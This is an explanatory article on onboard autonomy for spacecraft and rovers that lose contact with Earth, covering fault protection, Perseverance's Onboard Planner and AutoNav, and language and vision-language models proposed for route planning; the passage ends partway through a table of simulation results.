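# Generative AI for decisions aboard spacecraft and rovers when contact with Earth is lost

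## Why spacecraft lose contact and what they do when it happens

Engineers operate nearly every spacecraft from the ground. They send commands by radio, and the spacecraft sends back scientific data and readings of its own condition (telemetry). Between these exchanges, it follows stored instructions. But the spacecraft and the ground can lose contact for minutes, days or sometimes weeks, and the onboard software has to handle whatever happens in that time. Today that software consists almost entirely of rules and planning programs that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. In the last few years, research groups and space agencies have begun to ask whether generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, could make some of the decisions aboard spacecraft or help with them.

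Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose internal numbers have been tuned by training on large amounts of text. It produces new text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It can also produce plans and spacecraft commands, since these are text. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so its input can include a picture from a rover's camera. Inference means running a trained model to get an output.

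Where a model runs and how its output is used matter a great deal. Engineers can run a model on the ground and check its plan before transmitting it. A model can also run on a computer in orbit and answer questions while ordinary software flies the spacecraft. Or its output can control the spacecraft directly, in which case nobody can object until contact returns. News reports about AI in space often don't distinguish between these uses, but answering questions well in orbit doesn't show that a model can be trusted to control a spacecraft.

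### Delay and outage

Light-time delay is the time a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft. It is about 1.3 seconds to the Moon and roughly 3 to 22 minutes to Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. For Saturn, *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a round trip of 9,521 seconds, or about 79 minutes each way.

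Operators can correct a slowly developing problem despite a communication delay, because their messages still arrive. During an outage, they cannot exchange messages with the spacecraft, so they cannot help with even a slow problem until contact returns.

The most common outage occurs when an orbiter passes behind a planet or moon, which blocks the radio signal. A spacecraft in a low orbit around the Moon loses contact with Earth for about 45 minutes in every two hours, and HotHardware's *NASA’s 11-Year Mars Probe Lost After Tumbling Out Of Control* gives 20 to 30 minutes for one pass of NASA's MAVEN orbiter behind Mars. Operators can predict these gaps precisely. A lander on the far side of the Moon never has Earth in view, so China placed a relay satellite beyond the Moon before landing there in 2019.

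Mars missions face a longer interruption about every 26 months, when the planet passes almost directly behind the Sun as seen from Earth, according to *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June Due to Sun* from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs many of the agency's planetary missions. During this solar conjunction, hot, ionized gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere disturbs radio signals. JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction and Why Does It Matter?* explains that missions pause commanding because a spacecraft might act on a corrupted command, which is a greater concern than a lost one. In 2023 NASA sent nothing to its Mars fleet from 11 to 25 November, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023). It still usually received health reports during those two weeks, and total silence lasted only the two days when Mars was fully behind the Sun's disk.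 This one-way link makes little difference to decisions aboard, because operators who can see a fault but may not send a command cannot immediately help the spacecraft.

The pause can last longer than two weeks. The most recent one ran from 27 December 2025 to 20 January 2026, according to Thompson (2025), a member of the Curiosity rover's science team. Teams plan for the pause by keeping the work simple. In 2023 they spent months preparing to-do lists, parked both rovers, and left them to monitor the weather, radiation and changes on the surface around them.

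Communication is difficult at conjunction partly because the link is weak. De Curtò and colleagues calculate that a 64-kilobit-per-second radio link from Mars to Earth has a margin of 3.5 decibels at 2.25 times the Earth–Sun distance, but falls 1.5 decibels short at 2.67 times that distance, during conjunction. Cutting the rate to 4 kilobits per second restores a margin of 10.5 decibels. They add that the spacecraft must carry the instruction to lower its data rate in advance, since nobody can authorize the change at the time. The spacecraft therefore makes this decision itself, but a single stored rule is enough.

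Spacecraft can also lose contact when equipment on Earth fails or needs repair. NASA talks to distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, which has large dishes in California, Spain and Australia. Only one of them, near Canberra, can send commands to Voyager 2. When NASA took that dish out of service for upgrades in March 2020, Voyager 2 went without routine commands for about eleven months, although smaller dishes still received its data. Mars rovers similarly depend on the orbiters that relay most of their data.

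The remaining cause is a fault or a mistake that turns the spacecraft's antenna away from Earth. In July 2023 a wrong command tilted Voyager 2 by two degrees, enough to break contact. Operators restored contact in early August by sending a very strong signal from Canberra. If that had failed, the spacecraft would have realigned itself in October, because it is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year. Such an outage begins without warning and has no scheduled end, and the fault that caused it may also be draining the battery.

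### The standard response

Fault protection is the onboard software that detects faults and runs responses that engineers wrote and tested before launch or sent up later. Much of it consists of monitors, small routines that each compare a measurement with a limit. The measurement might be a battery voltage or the angle between where the spacecraft points and where it should point. One odd reading may be noise, so a monitor usually starts a response only after the value has stayed out of bounds for a set number of samples. When it can, the software handles the fault locally, for instance by switching from a failed heater to the spare, and the mission continues.

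If that does not fix the fault, or if the fault threatens the whole spacecraft, the software puts it into safe mode. The flight computer abandons the stored list of activities, switches off the instruments, turns the solar panels towards the Sun, keeps the heaters running and leaves a receiver on. Many spacecraft also switch from a high-gain antenna to a low-gain one. The high-gain antenna is a dish that carries a lot of data, but its narrow beam has to point accurately at Earth. The low-gain antenna has a wide beam that works from many orientations, but at a very low data rate. The software can put the spacecraft into a configuration it can survive in without diagnosing the fault, which people on the ground do later.

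A spacecraft in safe mode waits for instructions from Earth, and the command-loss timer covers the case in which none arrive. The timer counts down from a preset value, often several days, and every valid command from Earth resets it. If it reaches zero, the software responds as if part of the spacecraft's own radio equipment has failed, even when every monitor reads normal. It then goes through a fixed sequence of pointing at Earth again, changing to another antenna, swapping to the spare receiver, and perhaps restarting on the backup computer. It holds each configuration for some hours so that operators, who know the sequence, can try a command in each one. Before a solar conjunction, operators have to set the timer to run longer than the planned pause in commands, or the pause would trigger the sequence.

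The procedures a spacecraft follows when it loses contact are deliberately simple. Engineers can test each branch on the ground, and the people trying to find a silent spacecraft can predict what it will do. A language model aboard would have to improve on these procedures without giving up that predictability.

### MAVEN, December 2025

MAVEN had orbited Mars since 2014, studying the atmosphere and relaying data from the rovers. On 6 December 2025 it passed behind the planet as part of its routine orbit, and the Deep Space Network detected no signal when the spacecraft should have reemerged. NASA reported that month that it had received no telemetry since 4 December, but that a fragment of tracking data from 6 December suggested MAVEN was rotating unexpectedly and that its orbit may have changed.

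A review board that NASA convened in February 2026 used recordings from the network's receivers to work out that MAVEN had come out from behind Mars in safe mode and spinning. The spacecraft did not normally rotate, but it was turning at about 2.7 revolutions per minute, which probably drained its batteries over several hours (Kuthunur, 2026, *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*). Once the batteries were empty, the radio had no power, so switching between antennas and receivers could not restore contact.

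Operators spent months trying to regain contact with the orbiter. They sent commands to restart its computer without knowing whether it would receive them, and NASA reported that the Curiosity team pointed the rover's camera at the sky on 16 and 20 December to look for it. NASA declared the mission over on 3 June 2026. As of October, the agency had still not published a cause, according to Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte* (2026).

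Nobody outside the investigation knows what started the spin or whether the spacecraft still had the means to stop it, so it is unclear whether a more capable system aboard would have helped. The batteries lasted for hours, and a better decision in that time might have made a difference. Mars was then so far away that one exchange of messages took about forty minutes even over a working link. But if a thruster had stuck open or a tank had burst, even a correct diagnosis might have changed nothing.

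The loss of MAVEN also affected missions on the Martian surface. Kuthunur reports that MAVEN handled just over 8% of relay sessions in its lifetime but nearly 18% of the science data from the surface, and that with four relay orbiters left, the rovers' data sometimes arrive later. NASA has chosen Blue Origin to supply a new communications orbiter by the end of 2028, according to Exame.

Exame counts MAVEN as the second Mars orbiter that NASA has lost in routine operations this century. NASA did find a cause for the other loss, that of Mars Global Surveyor in 2006. Faulty commands from months earlier led the spacecraft to turn to an orientation meant to be safe, which exposed a battery to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and within about half a day both batteries were probably empty. The programmed response did not check whether the orientation was thermally safe.

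### When waiting is dangerous

Safe mode works well when a delay does little harm. A spacecraft cruising between planets with sunlight on its panels can stay in it for weeks, and the mission loses only some science. A parked rover with healthy batteries can wait with similarly little harm. Waiting becomes a problem when the situation gets worse in the meantime.

Landing is the clearest example. De Curtò and colleagues describe a seven-minute Mars descent with a signal round trip of 840 seconds, or seven minutes each way. By the time Earth receives the signal that the lander has reached the atmosphere, the lander has already landed or crashed. It has no safe configuration to enter partway down, so its software has to continue through faults, and some landers have been lost because the software acted on a wrong reading.

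Orbit insertion, the engine firing that slows a spacecraft enough for a planet to capture it, is similar. In December 2010 Japan's Akatsuki began a burn at Venus that should have lasted about twelve minutes, and soon afterwards it passed behind the planet. The burn stopped after less than three minutes. Akatsuki went into safe mode and survived in good condition, but it flew past Venus and could not try again for five years. Engineers commonly change the fault responses before such manoeuvres so that the computer restarts the burn where it can instead of shutting everything down.

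An emergency usually develops more slowly when a rover gets stuck. NASA's Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand in 2009 and could not move to tilt its solar panels towards the low winter Sun. Its last signal came in March 2010. Spirit's operators were in contact with it for months and could not free it, so it would be rash to assume that a model aboard would have succeeded. During an outage, however, operators cannot even try. If a solar-powered rover gets stuck and starts losing power on the first day of a conjunction, it may run down before anyone can send a new driving plan.

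When a crew is aboard, a spacecraft can't respond to a fire or an air leak by entering safe mode and waiting for instructions. Astronauts can act for themselves, and on a space station near Earth they can also get an answer from a room of specialists within seconds. Near Mars, an answer might take 45 minutes, and during an outage none would come. Software could then mostly offer advice and leave the decisions to the crew, which is a different job from controlling a spacecraft with nobody aboard.

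A broader argument for more onboard judgement is that spacecraft meet conditions nobody planned for. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about missions to places no spacecraft has visited. It argues that as spacecraft become easier to reconfigure through software, long delays, narrow bandwidth and intermittent contact make it increasingly infeasible to command them from the ground. It lists cases in which the environment made the original plan unworkable. The asteroid Bennu was so rocky that the OSIRIS-REx mission had to replace the navigation method for its touchdown, and the first rock that the Perseverance rover drilled for a sample crumbled to powder. These examples show that stored responses cannot cover everything, but not that the response had to come from on board, since in both cases people on Earth had time to work out what to do.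 The need for a new kind of onboard decision-maker is strongest when a surprise occurs during an outage and must be dealt with before contact returns, which is true of far fewer cases.

### A score for necessary autonomy

De Curtò and colleagues have tried to put a number on how far distance forces a spacecraft to decide for itself. Their paper, which also tests three language models on ten fault scenarios, compares seven designs from a portfolio of student projects, among them an underwater minesweeping swarm, satellites in Earth orbit and buoys on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan. They define the Autonomy Necessity Score as

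ANS = min(1, log10(t + 1) / 5)

where t is the round-trip latency in seconds. The logarithm compresses the range, so that each tenfold increase in a long delay adds about 0.2. For the Mars landing, t is 840, log10(841) is about 2.925, and division by 5 gives 0.585.

The formula can also cover an outage if t is the time until a reply could arrive. For 14 days without commands, t is 1,209,600 seconds. Its logarithm is about 6.08, and dividing by 5 gives 1.22, which the formula caps at 1. The table lists some of the paper's values alongside others calculated with the same formula.

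| Situation | t (seconds) | ANS |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit (paper) | 1 | 0.060 |
| Moon, round trip | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| Mars landing (paper) | 840 | 0.585 |
| 30 minutes behind Mars | 1,800 | 0.65 |
| Mars at 2.67 times the Earth–Sun distance, round trip | about 2,665 | 0.69 |
| Jupiter flyby (paper) | 5,190 | 0.743 |
| Saturn (paper) | 9,521 | 0.796 |
| Two days of silence at conjunction | 172,800 | 1 (capped) |
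| 14 days without commands | 1,209,600 | 1 (capped) |

The paper gives 840 seconds as the worst-case delay for Mars, but the distance it uses for conjunction implies more than three times that. The cap on the score matters more for outages, because the score reaches its maximum of 1 at about 28 hours. That suits delays within the solar system, but two days without contact gets the same score as two months.

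A more serious problem is that the formula includes only latency, although De Curtò and colleagues introduce the score as derived from the ratio of round-trip latency to the timescale of the critical event. The score therefore doesn't measure how urgent a decision is. A Mars landing and a constellation of navigation satellites around Mars both get 0.585, though the landing is over in seven minutes and a navigation satellite can often wait a day. Near Earth, the score can instead understate the need for onboard decisions. De Curtò and colleagues hold that a mission scoring 0.06 could in principle make every decision through the ground, but one of their two designs with that score has to hand over a hypersonic target in under half a second, and its worst-case round trip is one second.

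A separate chart plots latency against event time, which is a more useful comparison than the Autonomy Necessity Score. Dividing the time until help can arrive by the time until harm is done gives 2 for the Mars landing (840 seconds over 420). For a stuck rover with ten days of power left at the start of a 14-day conjunction, the ratio would be 1.4. For a healthy parked rover that could safely wait months, it would be far below 1 during the same conjunction, although both rovers have an Autonomy Necessity Score of 1.

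## The planning and navigation software that already decides aboard

Besides handling faults, a rover out of contact has to decide when to warm up its arm, whether it has enough charge for another picture, and which side of a boulder to drive around. NASA's Mars rovers already make many of these decisions with software that contains no language model. Anyone who proposes putting a language model aboard has to show it would do better than this software.

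### Perseverance's Onboard Planner

The main example is the planner on Perseverance, the rover that landed in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) gives two reasons for wanting a planner aboard. Operators have few opportunities to communicate with a rover, so they must send instructions for one or more Martian days (sols) at a time. They also cannot predict well how long many activities will take.

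For more than two years after Perseverance landed, operators gave each activity a fixed start time and a generous duration. If an activity finished early, the rover sat idle until the next one was due. To be safe, they also often had the rover heat its hardware for longer than necessary. On 5 October 2023 the mission switched to the Onboard Planner, a program that adjusts the schedule on Mars (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Its developers call it AI because it searches among possible schedules. It doesn't learn from data, and it can't add a science activity that nobody on Earth requested.

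Operators send a list of activities, such as a drive or a set of images. They specify each activity's priority, its expected duration, when it may start, which other activities it depends on and which hardware it needs warm. They also set limits on battery use. The planner takes the activity with the highest priority and looks for a start time that satisfies all the constraints. If it finds one, it reserves that time along with the necessary heating and time awake. Otherwise, it leaves the activity out. It then moves on to the next activity.

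*Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes the rover's planner as a priority-first scheduler without backtracking. Once the planner has placed an activity, it doesn't move that activity to make room for a less important one. Suppose a one-hour scan may start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, and a lower-priority one-hour observation has to start at 10:00. If the planner puts the scan at 10:00, it drops the observation, although starting the scan at 11:00 would have left room for both. Backtracking could find the better schedule but would need more computing time, which is scarce on a rover. Operators therefore sometimes have to consider the order in which the planner searches when they write a plan.

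Chien (2025) explains in *Trusted AI on Mars* that heating and sleep make planning harder. Motors and instruments have to reach a safe temperature before the rover uses them, and heating them takes more time and energy in the cold morning. Two activities that need the same part warm can share the heating. The rover also uses more power while awake than it generates, so it naps during the day to save energy. The planner decides when it sleeps and wakes.

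The planner builds a new schedule when a plan starts, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails or ends well before or after its scheduled time. A timer also triggers it about once an hour while the rover is awake. The planner bases each schedule on the current battery charge and what the rover has finished. If an arm measurement ends half an hour early, the planner might start the next drive sooner or let the rover sleep longer. It might also use the spare energy for an activity that operators marked as optional. If the measurement fails, the planner can drop the activities that depended on it and keep the rest.

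People still make most of the decisions that determine what the rover does:

| Matter | People on Earth | Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Choose all of them, and their targets | Runs or drops them |
| Priority | Rank the activities | Follows the ranking |
| Timing | Set the earliest and latest start | Picks the start time |
| Heating | Specify what must be warm | Decides when heating starts and how long it lasts |
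| Battery | Set the limits | Schedules sleep and activities within them |
| Spare time and energy | List optional activities | Runs them if resources allow |

Fault protection remains in place as a separate system and can still put the rover into safe mode.

### What the planner has achieved

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien. It had run its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol, and executed 11,864 activities requested by scientists and engineers. Each plan covered 1.7 sols on average, so the rover routinely went more than a day on a timetable that it kept revising on its own. By December 2025 the planner had passed 400 plans and 700 sols, according to Chien's later talk of the same title, *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026).

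These totals show that the planner works reliably, but they don't measure how much it helps. Chien and colleagues write that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly since the switch. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) describes a paper that puts the gain in science productivity at more than 10%. Since 2023, the rover has returned to the old method only during solar conjunctions, so nobody can compare the two over the same ground and season. Any figure for the gain has to come from a comparison with earlier years, when the rover was doing different work, or from an estimate of what the old method would have achieved.

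In an earlier analysis of more than 300 sols, which Chien calls informal, the rover successfully ran 96% of its optional activities, adding about 7.7% to the activities in its main plans. That figure counts activities, so it is a weak guide to their scientific value. It also leaves out the time saved when the rover ends a sol with more charge than expected, which Chien considers the more valuable effect. The team can then skip a day of recharging and finish work that spans many sols sooner. The planner can also improve measurements. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm, works best within a certain temperature range, and the old method often heated it beyond that range.

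The planner handles the ordinary gaps between contacts, but during conjunctions, which last longer, the mission goes back to fixed start times. One likely reason is that a parked rover with a short list of simple tasks leaves little to reschedule. Whatever the reason, the planner's two years of success are not evidence of how it would manage a busy rover through a long outage.

### How JPL came to trust it

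Development started in 2016, seven years before the planner took over. Much of that time went into showing that it would not endanger a rover worth billions of dollars.

JPL researchers worked out a formula for the number of computing steps the scheduler needs to plan *n* activities. The fastest-growing part of the formula is proportional to *n*³, so doubling the number of activities multiplies that part by eight. Every part has an upper limit for a plan of a given size, which the researchers used to prove that the scheduler always finishes. The analysis also led them to look up heating times in a table, which takes the same time whatever the input, instead of calculating them by repeated approximation.

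The researchers also gave up some performance to make the planner easier to check. While the planner is computing a new schedule, it does not change any activity due to start within a set period. The researchers built a model that could predict the computing time and shorten this period when possible. The model worked, but Chien reports that they judged the gain too small to justify the extra flight software and testing, so the planner uses a fixed period.

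Testing was difficult because each new schedule can change the rest of the day. If each of 16 revisions in a sol had only two possible results, the sol could unfold in 65,536 ways. The team therefore put most of its effort into testing individual capabilities against written requirements. It then ran longer scenarios converted from plans the rover had already carried out on Mars.

The mission introduced the automation in stages. In March 2021 it began using a scheduler on the ground to plan the rover's sleep and heating (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021). A companion tool let operators see why the scheduler had produced a given schedule. The team tested the onboard version on a replica rover in July and November 2022, then tested basic functions in three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023. The team held a full rehearsal on the replica in August. By the time the onboard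 planner took over in October, more than 150 staff had completed a seven-session course.

Operators still had to learn how plans could go wrong under the new system. With fixed start times, the margins between activities protected the later ones. The planner uses up those margins, so a set of images that runs long can push a drive past its latest permitted start. Chien recommends giving the earlier activity a cutoff time, so that the rover abandons the images and can still drive on time. The ground software also adds a short helper activity before any heated activity with less than 15 minutes of flexibility. This makes the rover wake up and start heating earlier, which uses some extra energy.

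Chien reports very few anomalies in flight, and none that forced the mission back to the old method. He leads JPL's AI work and helped develop the planner, so this isn't an independent assessment. Still, the planner's two years of continuous use on a working rover far exceed any language model's record of controlling a spacecraft.

### Driving and choosing targets

The Onboard Planner decides when a drive starts, and a separate system, AutoNav, steers the rover around hazards during the drive. The rover photographs the ground ahead with two cameras, builds a three-dimensional map from the images and looks for a safe path to the goal. AutoNav's path-finding software looks up to 15 metres ahead and checks the terrain under each of the six wheels separately, according to Clarksville Online's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready for Extended Journey and Rock Sampling* (2026). A second computer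 processes the images while the rover drives, whereas earlier rovers had to stop to do this.

Gough (2026) reports in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* that Perseverance has driven about 90% of its distance with AutoNav, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. The figure measures how much driving people have been willing to hand over to the software, not how much better it drives than they do. People still choose the destinations and mark areas that the rover must stay inside or avoid. In December 2025, a vision-capable AI planned a route in place of people for the first time, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

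People also set AutoNav's safety limits. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) describes how engineers changed the limits on tilt and clearance after running thousands of simulations.

A drive can also end because the rover's estimate of its position has become too imprecise. The error grows as the rover drives, and the software allows for it by enlarging the hazards on its map. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* gives an example from sol 385, when Perseverance was trying to drive through a narrow corridor. The enlarged hazards would eventually have closed off the route, and the rover would have had to wait for people to work out its position. A newer program finds the position on board by matching the rover's panoramas with images from orbit.

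AEGIS is software that chooses targets for the lasers on the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. Each laser vaporizes a tiny spot of rock, and an instrument measures the rock's composition from the light this gives off. AEGIS finds rocks in a camera image, measures properties such as their size and brightness, and ranks them against a description scientists chose in advance. It then points the laser at the best match. On Curiosity, its developers found that it picked the kind of target the scientists wanted 93% of the time, compared with an estimated 24% for aiming without looking at the scene.

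Scientists normally use AEGIS just after a drive, before images of the new location have reached Earth. In spring 2026 it also helped when Curiosity's data arrived too late for planning. Schwenzer (2026), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852–4858*, recalls that her team didn't know exactly where the rover was, so they put two AEGIS observations into the plan. A bad choice by AEGIS wastes one laser measurement and some time. This may partly explain why it reached Mars so much earlier than an onboard scheduler did. According to JPL, engineers proposed both for the Spirit and Opportunity mission in 2007, but NASA approved only AEGIS, which went into use in 2010.

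### Remote Agent, 1999

None of these systems diagnoses hardware failures, but an earlier one, Remote Agent, did. NASA flew it in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, and an executive issued the commands to carry it out. The third part, a diagnosis program called Livingstone, held a model of how each component behaves when it is working and when it has failed in known ways. Livingstone compared sensor readings with the model's predictions and searched for the most likely set of failures that would explain any mismatch.

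The experiment began on 17 May. The next day, the executive failed to switch off the ion engine when it should have. Two of its processes had to coordinate. One checked for a signal, found that it had not arrived, and prepared to wait for it. The signal came just after the check, before the wait began, so the process missed it and waited for a signal that had already come. This timing had never occurred in ground tests. Before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error in a different part of the executive by using a model checker, a program that systematically explores the possible orders of events.

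Operators saw from telemetry that the engine was still running and stopped the experiment. They ran Remote Agent again on 21 May and simulated three faults: an electronics unit that had stopped responding, a sensor giving false readings, and a thruster stuck shut. Remote Agent restarted the unit, ignored the sensor and switched to a steering mode that didn't need the thruster.

Remote Agent diagnosed the faults that its designers had prepared it for, but a fault in its own code stopped it. Contact with Earth limited the damage. Without it, the engine would have kept firing until fault protection or some other part of the spacecraft intervened. The software that Perseverance relied on 24 years later has a narrower job, since it leaves diagnosis to people and fault protection.

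### When a situation falls outside the models

Remote Agent and the rovers' software can choose only from actions that engineers have defined, and must stay within written constraints. Engineers can therefore check their decisions. An engineer can give the Onboard Planner thousands of plans and verify that the battery never falls below its limit in any resulting schedule, without having to understand every step of the search. Such tests can still miss an error, as they did when the executive got stuck on Deep Space 1, but once engineers find one, they can trace it to particular lines of code and correct it.

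The same restrictions leave the software with few options when something happens that its designers didn't represent. The Onboard Planner registers that an activity failed but has no model of why, and it can miss a problem entirely if every activity finishes normally. When Perseverance's first rock sample crumbled in August 2021, the rover completed its drilling steps and sealed a tube with no rock in it. The Onboard Planner was not yet in use, but nothing in those steps would have triggered a change to the schedule.

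AutoNav has a similar limitation. It judges the ground mainly by its shape, and the crust that Spirit broke through in 2009 looked firm. A rover can detect that its wheels are slipping and stop, but AutoNav cannot devise a way to free it. AEGIS would rank an unfamiliar kind of rock by the same size and brightness criteria as any other. Livingstone could identify combinations of failures that nobody had listed beforehand, but it couldn't identify a kind of failure that its models left out.

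In most such cases the software skips the activity or stops the rover, and people on Earth work out what to do next. When the rover can't wait for them, a language model might help by using general engineering knowledge to suggest an action that nobody had prepared. Software could still check that suggestion against the limits on battery charge and temperature, but a plan can meet those limits and still be based on a misunderstanding of what has happened.

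## Vision-language models that choose a rover's route

On 8 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on a route planned by Claude, a vision-language model from Anthropic. Two days later it drove another 246 metres in the same way. Claude ran on Earth, and people at JPL reviewed and changed its plan before sending it to the rover. The drives show how a model can turn pictures of the ground into commands that a rover can carry out, but they didn't test a model that decides alone.

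Researchers have also designed systems in which a model on board the rover would help steer it. These systems differ mainly in how much of the ordinary navigation software they keep.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

Engineers normally plan a rover's route as a series of waypoints, fixed spots where the rover takes up new instructions. According to JPL, waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. AutoNav steers around obstacles between them but can't plan far ahead, so someone still has to choose the route across the wider terrain. Claude chose it on sols 1,707 and 1,709.

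Claude's main inputs were images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation models, which are grids of terrain heights. JPL's engineers also supplied data and lessons from years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples in the images. It then joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path, reviewed its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

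Engineers next ran the commands through a digital twin, a software replica of the rover used to test commands before they are sent. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure, according to JPL, that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation, which the mission uses every day, also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables indicates how much of the rover's condition the twin tracks, but not how accurately it represents the ground. Engineers can use the twin to find commands that would tilt the rover too far on a known slope, but not to find sand that is softer than the terrain data imply.

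The two organizations describe the human contribution differently. JPL says in its announcement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", using the same imagery and data that those planners rely on. Anthropic reports that the rover drivers changed the route and had ground-level images that Claude had not been given. These images showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Both accounts can be true if JPL is describing only the first draft.

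Anthropic calls the changes minor, but the only one it describes concerned sand, which can trap a rover. Anthropic says that Claude's waypoints went through the simulation but does not say what the simulation predicted for this corridor, so it is unclear whether Perseverance would have had trouble on the original route.

It is also hard to say how much Claude contributed to the success. The drivers had corrected the plan, the twin had checked it, and AutoNav could steer around rocks, so a poorly placed waypoint might have led to a detour instead of an accident. A better test would compare routes that Claude and human drivers planned independently over the same ground, but neither account reports one. The drives were not unusually long either. Perseverance covered 411.7 metres in a single sol in June 2025, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

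The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time needed to plan a route. That would help the team on Earth but not a rover that is out of contact. To replan during an outage, the rover would need a model on board, along with orbital images and slope data. It would have its own ground-level pictures, which Claude lacked, but not the drivers who noticed the ripples.

The method does not seem to have become routine. In October 2026, Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, wrote that the team was exploring the use of generative AI to propose ways of steering AutoNav along the many legs of a longer route. The two December drives made up about 1% of the 45.22 kilometres Perseverance had driven by then.

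### Choosing how carefully to drive

An onboard model could handle a much smaller task than planning the whole route. *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4V only judges how difficult the ground ahead is. The model receives a colour image from the rover's camera and instructions to rate the rocks and the slope from 0 to 1. About every five seconds, it labels the terrain as flat, rocky or challenging, and the rover switches to the matching navigation mode.

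| Label | Speed | What the navigation software does |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.0 m/s | Follows a smooth path to the next waypoint without looking for hazards |
| Rocky | 0.8 m/s | Maps rocks and pits, then searches for a path around them |
| Challenging | 0.5 m/s | Maps the terrain's height, scores each cell for difficulty and takes the easiest path |

The researchers tested the system only in simulation. They first compared GPT-4V's labels with those of a conventional method that measures rocks and slopes on a height map. GPT-4V was right at 59 of 60 rover positions, and the conventional method at 55. GPT-4V did better where rocks were visible in the image but lay beyond the edge of the height map. But the difference is only four positions, and the researchers set the conventional method's thresholds by hand, so other thresholds might have changed the result.

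The rover then crossed about 412 metres of mixed terrain. This took 602.6 seconds with GPT-4V choosing the mode and 1,081.7 seconds in the slowest mode all the way. The paper reports a 79.5% gain in efficiency because the second time is 1.795 times the first. Travel time fell by about 44%.

This result comes from a single course and depends heavily on how much of that course was flat. The rover covered 52% of the distance in its fastest mode. The baseline matters even more. It always used the slowest mode, so the comparison measures the benefit of switching modes rather than the benefit of using GPT-4V. A conventional method that switched between the same three modes might have saved nearly as much time.

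The simulated rover was also much faster than current rovers. Even in its slowest mode, it drove about 15 times as fast as Perseverance did on its record 411.7-metre drive, which took 4 hours and 24 minutes.

A wrong label can be dangerous. If the model labels a boulder field as flat, the rover speeds up and stops looking for boulders. In tests of the fastest mode, the rover completed only one run in five on rocky ground and none on challenging ground. Labeling flat ground as a boulder field mostly slows the rover down. GPT-4V made its one error on rocky ground, but Cheng and colleagues do not report which wrong label it gave.

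GPT-4V also runs on OpenAI's servers, so a rover could not use it after losing contact with Earth. A model small enough to run on the rover would have to match GPT-4V's accuracy, and the study did not test one.

### Scoring every pixel

*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a larger role. It uses models that score how well each pixel in an image matches a short text description, and that output a map of these scores instead of text. In the simulations, the description was the single word "ground".

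The software turns the scores into a path in several steps:

1. It projects the scores onto a map of the area in front of the rover, assuming that the ground is flat.
2. It erases low-scoring spots that are small enough to drive over, then widens the remaining ones so that the rover keeps its distance. For a simulated Perseverance, this margin was 2.15 metres.
3. It converts each score into a speed and calculates the quickest path to the goal.
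4. It repeats the process with a new image every second.

The conversion in the third step is

c = sV′ + ε

where V′ is the adjusted score of a map cell, *s* is a scaling factor and ε is a small minimum speed. With Grounded SAM 2, one of the two models in the simulations, *s* was 8 and ε was 0.1. A cell with a score of 1 therefore gets a speed of 8.1, and a cell with a score of 0 gets 0.1. These values only guide the search and are not the rover's actual speeds. In effect, the planner will take a detour over good ground up to 81 times as long before it crosses a cell with a score of 0. It never rules such a cell out completely.

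Ku and colleagues first tried OWLS on a four-wheeled rover in a hallway and an outdoor field. With Grounded SAM 2, the rover avoided stationary obstacles in all ten trials. When people or boxes moved into its path, it succeeded in four of five trials indoors and two of five outdoors.

They then simulated Perseverance on 100 Martian terrains and India's Pragyan rover on 100 lunar ones. Each rover had 60 seconds to reach a target 10 metres away. The baseline was NoMaD, a navigation model trained on more than 100 hours of robot driving.

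| Simulated rover | OWLS with Grounded SAM 2 | OWLS with SAM 3 | NoMaD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance on Mars | 58% | 60% | 23% |
| Pragyan on the Moon | 75% | 77% | 35% |

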